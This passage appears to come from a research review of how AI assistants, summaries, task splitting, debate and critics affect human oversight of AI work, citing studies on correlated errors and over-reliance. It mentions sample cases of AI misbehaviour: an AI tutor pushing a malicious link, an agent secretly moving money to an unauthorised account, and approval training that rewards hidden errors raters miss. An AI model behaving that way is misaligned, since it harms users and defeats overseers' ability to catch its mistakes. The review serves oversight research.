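The assistant and the system under review are often different AI systems, but they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the system produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them wrong, and the assistant judges 90% of the 1,000 correctly and misjudges the other 100. The table shows how much the result depends on which 100 pieces the assistant misjudges, using the same g and l as before.

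| Assistant's mistakes that fall on the system's errors | System's errors the assistant catches | False alarms | Effect on the overseer's accuracy on those 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 (unrelated mistakes) | 90 | 90 | +11.5 points |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | −2.5 points |
| 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | −20 points |

The assistant in the last row approves everything and is still 90% accurate. Even a 95% accurate assistant would catch only 50 errors if all its mistakes fell on the system's errors, far fewer than the less accurate assistant in the first row catches. If the coding agent and the assistant both wrongly assume that payment companies always discard duplicate requests, the assistant would miss the resulting error in the refund change, however good it is at reviewing other code.

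Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given them too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and noted that this is happening while people rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot.

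Recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. By one statistical measure, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading models with weaker ones doubled that measure, but a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best three. An assistant therefore has to be good at the task as well as different from the system it checks.

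Partial independence still helps. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would mislead any reader.

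Something similar may hold for reviewing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of 150 planted errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence.

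An assistant can also rely on too much of the same information as the overseer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistant's worth as what it adds to what the person already knows. Suppose an engineer gives the refund change even odds of being safe, then reads a test report that is four times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one. The chance of safety is now 80%. An assistant that has read only the same report also approves the change. The engineer treats this approval as fresh evidence of the same strength and raises the figure to 94%, which counts the report twice. In the paper's model, a weak assistant whose information moderately overlaps with the person's makes decisions worse, but a stronger one can make up for the double counting.

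### Checking as a choice about effort

Over-reliance can be a reasonable choice about effort. Checking is worthwhile if the effort is smaller than the expected loss it prevents, which is the chance that the assistant is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the loss the error would cause. Suppose a check takes four minutes and finds half of the assistant's errors, and an undetected error causes the overseer 100 minutes of trouble. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check prevents five minutes of trouble on average, which is more than the four minutes it takes, so the overseer checks, and 5% of the items end up wrong.

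Now suppose the assistant improves and is wrong only 7% of the time. A check now saves only three and a half minutes, so the overseer stops checking and 7% of the items end up wrong, a worse result than with the weaker assistant. With an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, the results are the best so far, although nobody is checking. The danger is greatest when an assistant is good enough to make checking seem pointless but not good enough to replace it. The danger also grows if the overseer bears only a small part of the harm from a mistake and customers or the public, for example, bear the rest.

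*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the effort account in five studies with 731 participants. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The studies measured over-reliance by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route appeared as a highlighted line, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of turns, which took much more effort to follow, was no better than a suggestion alone. In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighting made no difference.

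People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. A maze is an unusually favourable case, since anyone who sees the route cross a wall knows it is wrong, and few errors in software or research are that obvious.

Programmers interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described similar choices. They checked AI work more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and a run of successes made further checking seem less worthwhile. Deliberate choice does not explain why some noticed only afterwards that they had become careless. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which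 people put in less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight overall. So the same person can check too little and also ignore good advice.

Assistance can do harm even if the overseer reasons without error. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients. Treatment brings a benefit of 3 to the 10% of patients with a severe illness and a benefit of 1 to the 30% with a mild illness, but a loss of 3 to the 60% with a condition that makes it harmful. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and the average benefit is 0.364 per patient.

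An AI system then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the others, because finding the mild cases is no longer worth the effort. The others go untreated, since treatment would harm two-thirds of them. The average benefit falls about 18%, to 0.300, but the doctor is better off than before once the effort of testing is subtracted. A hospital that measured only the AI's accuracy and the doctor's satisfaction would miss the fall in benefit.

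Chen, Lin and Huang prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The proof assumes that the overseer can gather any amount of information, with effort that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. A check that takes a fixed amount of time, like the four-minute one above, can lead to harm even with two states. Chen, Lin and Huang also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions. This doesn't contradict the maze studies, because the highlighted route made the advice easier to check, while advice that is only easier to absorb gives people another reason to stop looking.

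### What a summary has to keep

An overseer who reads a summary catches an error only if the summary keeps the detail that reveals it and the overseer notices that detail. The chance of catching an error is therefore the share of errors whose revealing details the summary keeps, times the share of those errors that the overseer notices. A summary helps the overseer catch more errors only if this product is higher than the share the same person would notice in the full record.

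The full record of an agent's work is its trace, which lists the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. People reading traces can miss small errors with large effects, as participants did in user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an overseer notices 30% of the errors in a full trace. A summary keeps the evidence of only 40% of the errors, but the overseer notices 90% of those. The overseer then catches 36% of all the errors with the summary, slightly more than with the full trace. At these detection rates, the summary is better than the trace if it keeps the evidence of more than a third of the errors (0.30/0.90).

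A reader of the trace has some chance of catching any of the errors, though, while a reader of the summary can't catch the 60% it leaves out. The missing errors may also be the most serious. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. This is more likely if the agent writes the summary itself, because it has no reason to mention a step it doesn't recognise as a mistake. The summary then shares errors with the work it describes, just as an assistant can.

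An overseer can recover some of the missing errors by reading a random tenth of the omitted material. If each of those errors shows up in a single passage, the sample contains 6% of all errors. An overseer who reads the sample no more carefully than a full trace notices 30% of the errors in it, which raises the share of all errors noticed from 36% to 37.8%. An overseer who reads it as carefully as they read the summary notices 90%, which raises the share to 41.4%. The break-even point falls from 33% to somewhere between 26% and 31%. The gain is smaller for errors that appear only when the reader connects two passages, like the double refund, because a random tenth of the material includes both passages only about 1% of the time.

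Sampling is better at showing what a summary tends to leave out. If the same kind of omitted error occurs in 30 traces, an overseer who carefully reads a tenth of the omitted material in each has a 94% chance of finding it at least once. The overseer can then change the summary instructions so that future summaries include such details.

The case for summaries is stronger when the overseer's time is limited. Suppose a full trace takes three hours to read, a summary takes ten minutes and the sample takes another 18. In three hours, the overseer could read one of six traces in full and catch about 5% of the errors in all six, or read all six summaries with their samples and catch 38% to 41%. Even without sampling, summaries that kept only 6% of the errors would do slightly better than reading one trace in six. A fair test therefore compares a summary with what the overseer would have read without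 it.

### Training on approval

In both models, the errors are fixed, but training on an overseer's approval changes which errors a system makes. Suppose 1,000 pieces of work contain 50 obvious errors and 50 hidden ones, and the overseer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Suppose also that each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often the overseer catches them.

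After one round, five obvious errors and 45 hidden ones remain. After two, about 41 remain, nearly all of them hidden. The number of errors the overseer catches has fallen by 91%, from 50 to between four and five, while the actual number of errors has fallen by only 59%. The system has improved, but it looks much better than it is. The overseer is just as careful as before, but the share of errors it catches has dropped from 50% to 11%.

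Training can also make hidden errors more common, because it rewards wrong answers that raters like. Bowkis and colleagues expect approval training to have such effects on automated safety research, because nobody can reliably tell whether a conclusion is right. They add that AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers never think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch.

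Giving the overseer an assistant during training exposes more errors, so training can remove more of them. The errors that survive are mostly those that both the overseer and the assistant miss. If the same assistant later helps check the finished system, it judges a smaller share of the remaining errors correctly than its earlier record suggests, possibly below the break-even point. Using several assistants helps with mistakes that only one of them makes, but according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging their scores cannot remove errors that all of them endorse.

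Summaries have the same problem, because if raters see only summaries, training does little to discourage errors that the summaries omit. Having raters check random passages of the original discourages some of these errors, since the system can't learn in advance which omissions are safe. A check that developers never use for training is also useful, since the system has had no chance to adapt to it.

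### Turning computation into understanding

The optimistic case for assistants is that finding an error is often much harder than confirming it. Computation costs much less than an expert's time, so an assistant can search thousands of possibilities and give the overseer only the result. For the refund change, it could run the new code with a slow database, try many sequences of events, and produce a log showing one customer receiving the same refund twice. The engineer could repeat the test and see both payments without knowing how the assistant found the error.

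Help of this kind can have a low break-even point. If the assistant is wrong, it has no working demonstration to show, so the error takes up some of the engineer's time but rarely leads to a wrong decision. With g still at 15 and l down from 20 to 2, the assistant needs to be right on only about 12% of the items. False alarms still use up attention, and OpenAI has a formula for when a review comment is worth making.

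Summaries can also use computation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to convey its findings. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Its score would measure how well the new studies preserved those conclusions. Developers could then train the first agent to raise that score, although a high score would not mean the original conclusions were correct.

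Quick confirmation works best for errors that somebody can demonstrate. An assistant that finds no error after a million attempts cannot offer comparable proof that the code is safe. It can list the sequences of events it tried, and an engineer who knows the payment system may notice that one is missing.

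## Experiments that split the work

Splitting a judgement should make each part easier, but it also adds judgements, so errors have more chances to build up. Researchers have tested this with film reviews, novels, exam questions and tax cases. The results depend heavily on who chooses the parts and who combines the answers.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step of it. A staff member read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person added quotations that counted against the claim.

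The judges did not see the review. Some saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with about four steps each. At best, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, a recall of 96%. But they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so precision was only 63% and accuracy was 69%. False alarms are expected when one weak step is enough to reject a whole argument.

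Ought chose the scoring rule behind these figures after seeing the judgements. A claim failed if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step rated that step below 23%. The choice of rule greatly affected accuracy because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Under another rule, where a step passed only if about three-quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, accuracy was below 60%, not far from guessing.

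It is also unclear whether the subclaims helped. When judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, accuracy was 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference from the version with subclaims was real. The version with subclaims used about 32 judgements per claim, although one person can read a review of about 5,000 characters in a few minutes. Ought was developing a method for much longer texts that would be too long to read in full. Only the staff who supplied the correct answers had read the full reviews, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the judges lost by seeing only parts.

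Ought then examined nine false claims that had passed under the second scoring rule. In eight of them, judges had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its heated reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. Judges of the top step saw four relevant subclaims and did not notice the missing evidence. The person arguing against the claim couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that something was absent.

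Another false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, rested on the reviewer's words "kids" and "brats". The review hinted elsewhere that the activists were adults, but the hints were too scattered for a short quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph about a woman's daily humiliations gave a good impression of the film, but no single sentence in it did. Splitting the work reduced reasoning depth, but it also took away knowledge that any reader of the review would have had.

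### Errors that pass upward

Ought's judges had to assume that the subclaims were true when they judged the top step. Similarly, the people who rated upper-level book summaries for Wu and colleagues could check them only against the lower-level summaries.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had seen too little of the chapter and wrote "her hand in marriage". A rater checking the next level's summary against this one would count it as accurate if it repeated the mistake, and might count it as unfaithful if it corrected the mistake.

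Important content can also disappear even if no summary is false. Each round shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten, so small signs of growing love or resentment could drop out of every chapter summary, even if they added up to a main theme of the book. A clue in a mystery novel may be left out because it seems minor until the ending explains it.

To measure the total effect, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. The model's full summaries also scored significantly lower than its work on any single stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

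An overseer who saw only the ratings for each stage would therefore have overestimated the quality of the finished summaries. More training at the upper levels did not solve the problem. Models trained on whole books did about as well as models trained only on the opening section of each book, and the last whole-book model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Having someone judge a few finished products in full is expensive, but it can reveal errors that every stage passed along.

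### Dividing a question between people and an AI

In both of these projects, people judged all the parts or rated samples from every level. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested a version in which an AI model handles most of the parts itself. The researchers wanted to know whether a benefit that Jain and colleagues had found in fact-checking would extend to other work. They had 420 people without specialist training answer 1,886 questions from nine sources, and allowed them to search the web. On the 952 questions in the main test, the most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

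The researchers then selected 191 questions on which the model was least confident, taking some from each source in the comparison. New participants answered these questions with one of two forms of help.

For 59 of the participants, the model split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. In a form of confidence routing, it kept the answers it rated 0.8 or above and sent the other subtasks to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, the model made 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 1.77 of them, or 20%, to people.

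The other 46 participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then answered the whole question themselves. The table shows how many answers were right on the 122 questions reserved for testing. For people, it counts the most common answer to each question.

| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | People shown two candidate answers | Question split between people and AI | AI alone |
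|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether an AI is deceiving someone (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

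Splitting the work gave the worst total, but the samples were small and most of the differences could be due to chance. The smallest of the three deception sets had only four questions, so a single answer could change its score by 25 percentage points.

Splitting the work helped most clearly in the online searches, where it did better than either people or the model alone. These questions, such as which politician joined a council in the year that two other events happened, often required several facts. Each fact can be looked up separately, and the model sent people almost half of the subtasks. Splitting also produced right answers to two specialist questions that neither people nor the model had answered correctly alone. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, a question that is easier once someone knows what to look up.

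On the long stories, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, from 6 right answers to 10. But people handled only 0.5% of these subtasks, and the model also got 10 right when it answered the questions without splitting them. The gain therefore came from having the model read instead of people, so it provides little evidence about whether splitting helps an overseer.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The only question still answered correctly was about a chemical synthesis with steps in a fixed order. The others required several expert judgements at once, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements while identifying its symmetry. For some questions, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, without asking for help, and still got the final answer wrong.

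The true loss may be smaller, because the right option on these questions was always first. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions, which may have raised the unaided score. Even so, the split version also did worse than the model alone.

Some of the logic puzzles went unsolved because the model left out the hardest part. It included subtasks for translating each person's statement into formal logic, but none for working out which combination of statements could be true.

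### When the parts leave out the question

For the deception questions, participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and said whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. All 17 answers were wrong when the work was split. One passage in the paper describes this as a gain of zero points, but the detailed results show that, compared with people working unaided, scores fell by 57, 17 and 100 points on the three sets.

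The subtasks covered the topic of each conversation, not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person.

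In a third set of conversations, the assistants might have been promoting false answers to factual questions. The subtasks at least included checking the false claim. But the two subtasks given to people were about sources and alternative motives, not directly about deception.

Splitting the work produced no correct answers, even on the nine questions that unaided people had got right. A result like this would happen by chance about once in 250 times. Random guessing should have produced correct answers to about half of these yes-or-no questions, so a score of zero suggests that many of the final answers did not address the question at all.

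Routing subtasks by the model's confidence could not fix the split, because the model's confidence in an answer about weeds doesn't show whether the tutor is honest. People received only 2% to 13% of the subtasks in the three sets, so they had few chances to object. The model's confidence was no more useful for whole questions. Across 306 deception transcripts, it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

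This matters because people could help the most on these tasks. In the main test, unaided people were right and the model wrong on 85 of the 952 questions, and about a third of those 85 concerned deception. A routing rule based on confidence sent only nine of the 85 to people.

The researchers suggest telling the model to write subtasks for checking whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits its stated goal. They also propose showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested either idea, and the second would mostly do away with splitting the work.

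### Showing two candidate answers instead

Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers still judged the whole question. Their individual answers were correct 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people. Using the most common answer to each question instead reduces the gain from about 10 points to about 3, because combining answers already corrects some individual mistakes.

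Most of the gain came from questions that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions that the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants still adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61% of their answers to these questions. Those answers were right 22% of the time, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, while answers that rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

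The researchers call this over-reliance. Participants as a group did not over-rely under the stricter definition, which requires people to do worse with help than without it. Shi and colleagues found a large drop on such questions with a similar form of help, but they did not limit their comparison to questions where the model lacked confidence.

Suggestions did harm on some questions, which the average does not show. On 15 of the 191 questions, neither suggestion was right, and the group with help answered wrongly while the unaided group answered correctly. Some of these questions involved judging humour, and others were tedious logic problems where a suggestion offered a shortcut. Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. With a long story, readers knew what to look for once they had a candidate answer. In the deception transcripts, a warning from the model led people to look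 again at behaviour they might have dismissed.

According to the researchers, splitting avoided this uneven pattern because participants answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But the paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw those answers. The methods section and a picture of the interface indicate that they did, while two later passages say that they did not. The experiment therefore can't show that hiding answers protects people from over-reliance. Splitting also did not significantly change accuracy, either on the questions the model got right or on those it got wrong.

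### How finely to split

Even a sensible split can be too fine. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested this with AI agents that worked out value added tax on sales between countries. Each of 40 invented cases involved five steps: classifying the goods or services, choosing which country's rules apply, finding the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the seller or the customer accounts for the tax. A program with fixed rules supplied the right answers. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same but assigned the steps to one, two, three or five agents, and ran each arrangement 200 times.

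| Number of AI workers | Accuracy | Wrong results out of 200 | Failures that began at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 56 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 34 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 34 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 46 | 39 |

The single worker often chose the wrong country's rules. These errors disappeared when one worker did the first two steps and another did the rest. With five workers, 39 of the 46 failures began at the last step, where one worker had to combine records it had not produced. In the two- and three-worker versions, the worker that made the final decision had also found the rate and checked for exemptions.

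Before running the experiment, Santos decided that a moderate split would count as the best size only if it clearly beat both the single worker and the finest split, which used five workers. It clearly beat the single worker, but its six-point lead over the five workers could be due to chance, so the result only suggests that a moderate split is best. The moderate splits also used more text than the single worker, which may explain part of their lead over it.

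Santos also replaced one step's record with a false one that was in the right format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with several. Later workers treated the false record as fact, much as Wu and colleagues' raters had to accept the lower-level summaries. The system replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and later workers had sometimes already used the false record.

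A study of AI workers can show how splitting the work changes where errors occur, because the researcher can repeat the same cases hundreds of times and change only the split. Human reviewers would also have difficulty combining short records without seeing the reasoning behind them. But the study can't show when a human overseer starts to skim, because AI workers don't tire as review volume rises. Unlike these workers, people can also ask a colleague about a strange record. The workers calculated the tax themselves, and checking someone else's answer may call for a different split.

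*Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes a way to decide when human annotation work is worth splitting. Annotation means marking up text, for example by finding every name and labelling it as a person, company or place. The paper's model adds up four burdens on the annotator: the text to read, the labels to consider, the number of possible answers, and the number of new things to identify. A split is worthwhile only if the total for the parts is no higher than for the whole task.

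Splitting a task helps mainly by reducing the number of possible answers. Once someone has marked where the names are, the next person doesn't have to consider every stretch of text. But annotators have to return to the same text and instructions for each part. If a document has 50 names and there are ten possible labels, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label for each name produces 500 questions, while asking annotators to choose a label for each name produces only 50. Gandhi and Strubell give this kind of split as an example of going too far, though they did not test it on annotators.

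The researchers expect splitting to be worthwhile for most complex annotation, and two splits saved time in their earlier experiments. But their model treats every possible answer as adding to the annotator's burden, including absurd ones a person would never consider. They acknowledge this limitation, which means the model may exaggerate the benefit for people.

Repeated reading can take a lot of time when overseers need a lot of background. If 20 people each judge one part and each needs ten minutes of background reading, they spend more than three hours in total on the background alone. One person could read it once and judge all 20 parts, but would then have to do all the reviewing.

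Gandhi and Strubell also warn that early mistakes carry over into later steps. They advise having the strongest annotator identify what the later steps will describe. When overseers split a review, the comparable job is choosing the questions. In the deception experiment, the researchers left that job to the model.

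## Experiments that give human judges an AI assistant

An overseer who judges a whole piece of work is less likely to overlook the main question, but may lack the knowledge or time to answer it. An AI assistant can provide some of that knowledge and save some time. How much it helps depends on what it shows the overseer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most detailed comparison, testing nine kinds of help on one fact-checking task.

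### Sending people the uncertain cases

The task used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, might be that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

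Jain and colleagues also trained an AI checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they meant for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict was its answer, and the share of usable runs that reached it was its confidence.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, without special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time when their most common answer was used. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the most common human answer was right 71.3% of the time. Confidence routing, which used people's answers on those 280 sentences and the checker's on the other 1,638, was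 right 89.3% of the time, more often than either alone.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain could be smaller on new ones, although a range of other cut-offs also worked. Routing also can't correct the checker's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would have seen. Its confidence was still a good guide to its accuracy, unlike that of the model that judged deception in the splitting experiment.

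### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

The checker's work had five parts that a rater might see: search results, selected quotations (which the researchers called evidence), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated sentences that the checker was unsure about. One group had no help and could only search the web. Eight saw different parts of the checker's work, from search results alone to everything at once, and one saw two opposed arguments. All nine groups with help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

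The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for five of the groups. The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
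| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 71.3% in the first row only happens to match the majority's accuracy on all 280 sentences.)

Reasoning and verdicts together helped most when the checker was right, by about 15 points, and hurt most when it was wrong, by about 16. The small overall gain could be due to chance. Evidence alone helped by 8 points when the checker was right and caused no loss when it was wrong, so it had no break-even point under the break-even model.

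Raters did not clearly over-rely on verdicts shown alone. They did over-rely when a verdict came with reasoning, or with only a confidence figure. The effect of the confidence figure is surprising, because it never exceeded about 62% on these sentences, only a little better than a coin toss. Jain and colleagues cite earlier papers, including *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021), for the finding that explanations and confidence figures do not reliably help people trust an AI system by the right amount, and can make over-reliance worse.

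Showing raters the evidence without the verdict may have avoided the problem because the checker could find a useful quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who saw only the quotation could draw a better one. "Checker wrong" describes the checker's verdict, which the evidence group never saw, so it is a weak indication of whether the evidence was misleading.

Raters took longer with every form of assistance than without it, especially with bare search results, and evidence also slowed them considerably. But extra effort alone does not seem to explain the gain in accuracy. When the researchers offered unaided raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, those raters also slowed down, but their accuracy on the 280 sentences was only 68.9%. Among raters offered the same bonus, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with evidence, a difference that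 could be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus still relied too much on reasoning and verdicts, although higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where errors were easier to see.

The statistical support for giving judges evidence is modest. It was the only one of nine forms of help that clearly beat having none, and even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one differing from the baseline by this much. The researchers therefore ran the evidence version again with 264 people, enough to take the most common answer on each sentence. That answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these answers reached 91.3% accuracy overall. But this run was open to everyone who had taken part before, and the researchers did not run an unaided group alongside it for comparison.

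### What changed with practice

A later wave of experiments did include such a group, and by then the raters had become better at the task. Unaided people were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences to 70.0%.

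With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when practised raters had no help, 90.5% when they had evidence and 88.9% when they saw everything. Practice alone therefore closed about half of the gap between 89.3% and 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the 91.3%, so the experiments don't show how much of that gain came from the evidence.

The same checker helped better raters less. People who are right 74% of the time make fewer mistakes for an assistant to correct than people who are right 67% of the time, and give more correct answers for it to overturn. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers may therefore choose one that makes those reviewers less accurate a few months later. It can guard against this by repeating the test, with an unaided group each time.

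### Two opposed arguments

One group saw the checker's best arguments both for and against a sentence being accurate. This group had the lowest accuracy of the ten, although the difference from having no help could be due to chance. Its raters did not over-rely on the checker, but they also did not become more accurate on the sentences the checker got right.

A rater who sees one verdict can follow it, which helps when the verdict is right and harms when it is wrong, but a rater who sees two opposed verdicts has to choose between them. The display also hid which verdict the checker had reached more often, so raters had to work out for themselves which argument was weaker. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, and nobody had trained the checker to argue for both sides. Both arguments came with quotations like those that had helped the evidence group, but the text was twice as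 long as in the next longest version, so some raters may have stopped reading. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the help altogether.

They also cite Bansal and colleagues for a similar trade-off, in which contrasting explanations reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the splitting experiment, by contrast, people who saw two candidate answers often adopted one even when the model was wrong.

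*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from showing people opposing arguments. In the trial, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot, an early version of GPT-3.5. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the chatbot alone.

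Debate has worked better when the debaters reply to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and each person judged only one debate. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Their accuracy before the debate was below chance, which left plenty of room to improve, and afterwards they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

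After a debate, the judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Across a larger group that included judges who later discussed the debate, 61.3% of the judgements made just after it were correct. Of the 28% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. An organisation could accept these high-confidence judgements and review the rest. A vote among several judges was correct 62.5% of the time, and discussing the debate did not make the judges more accurate.

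### Critics that search for errors

An assistant can also concentrate on finding faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to write comments on faults in Python code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one. They then rated several critiques, and training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they rated highly. The inserted bugs helped the contractors rate the critiques, because they knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention.

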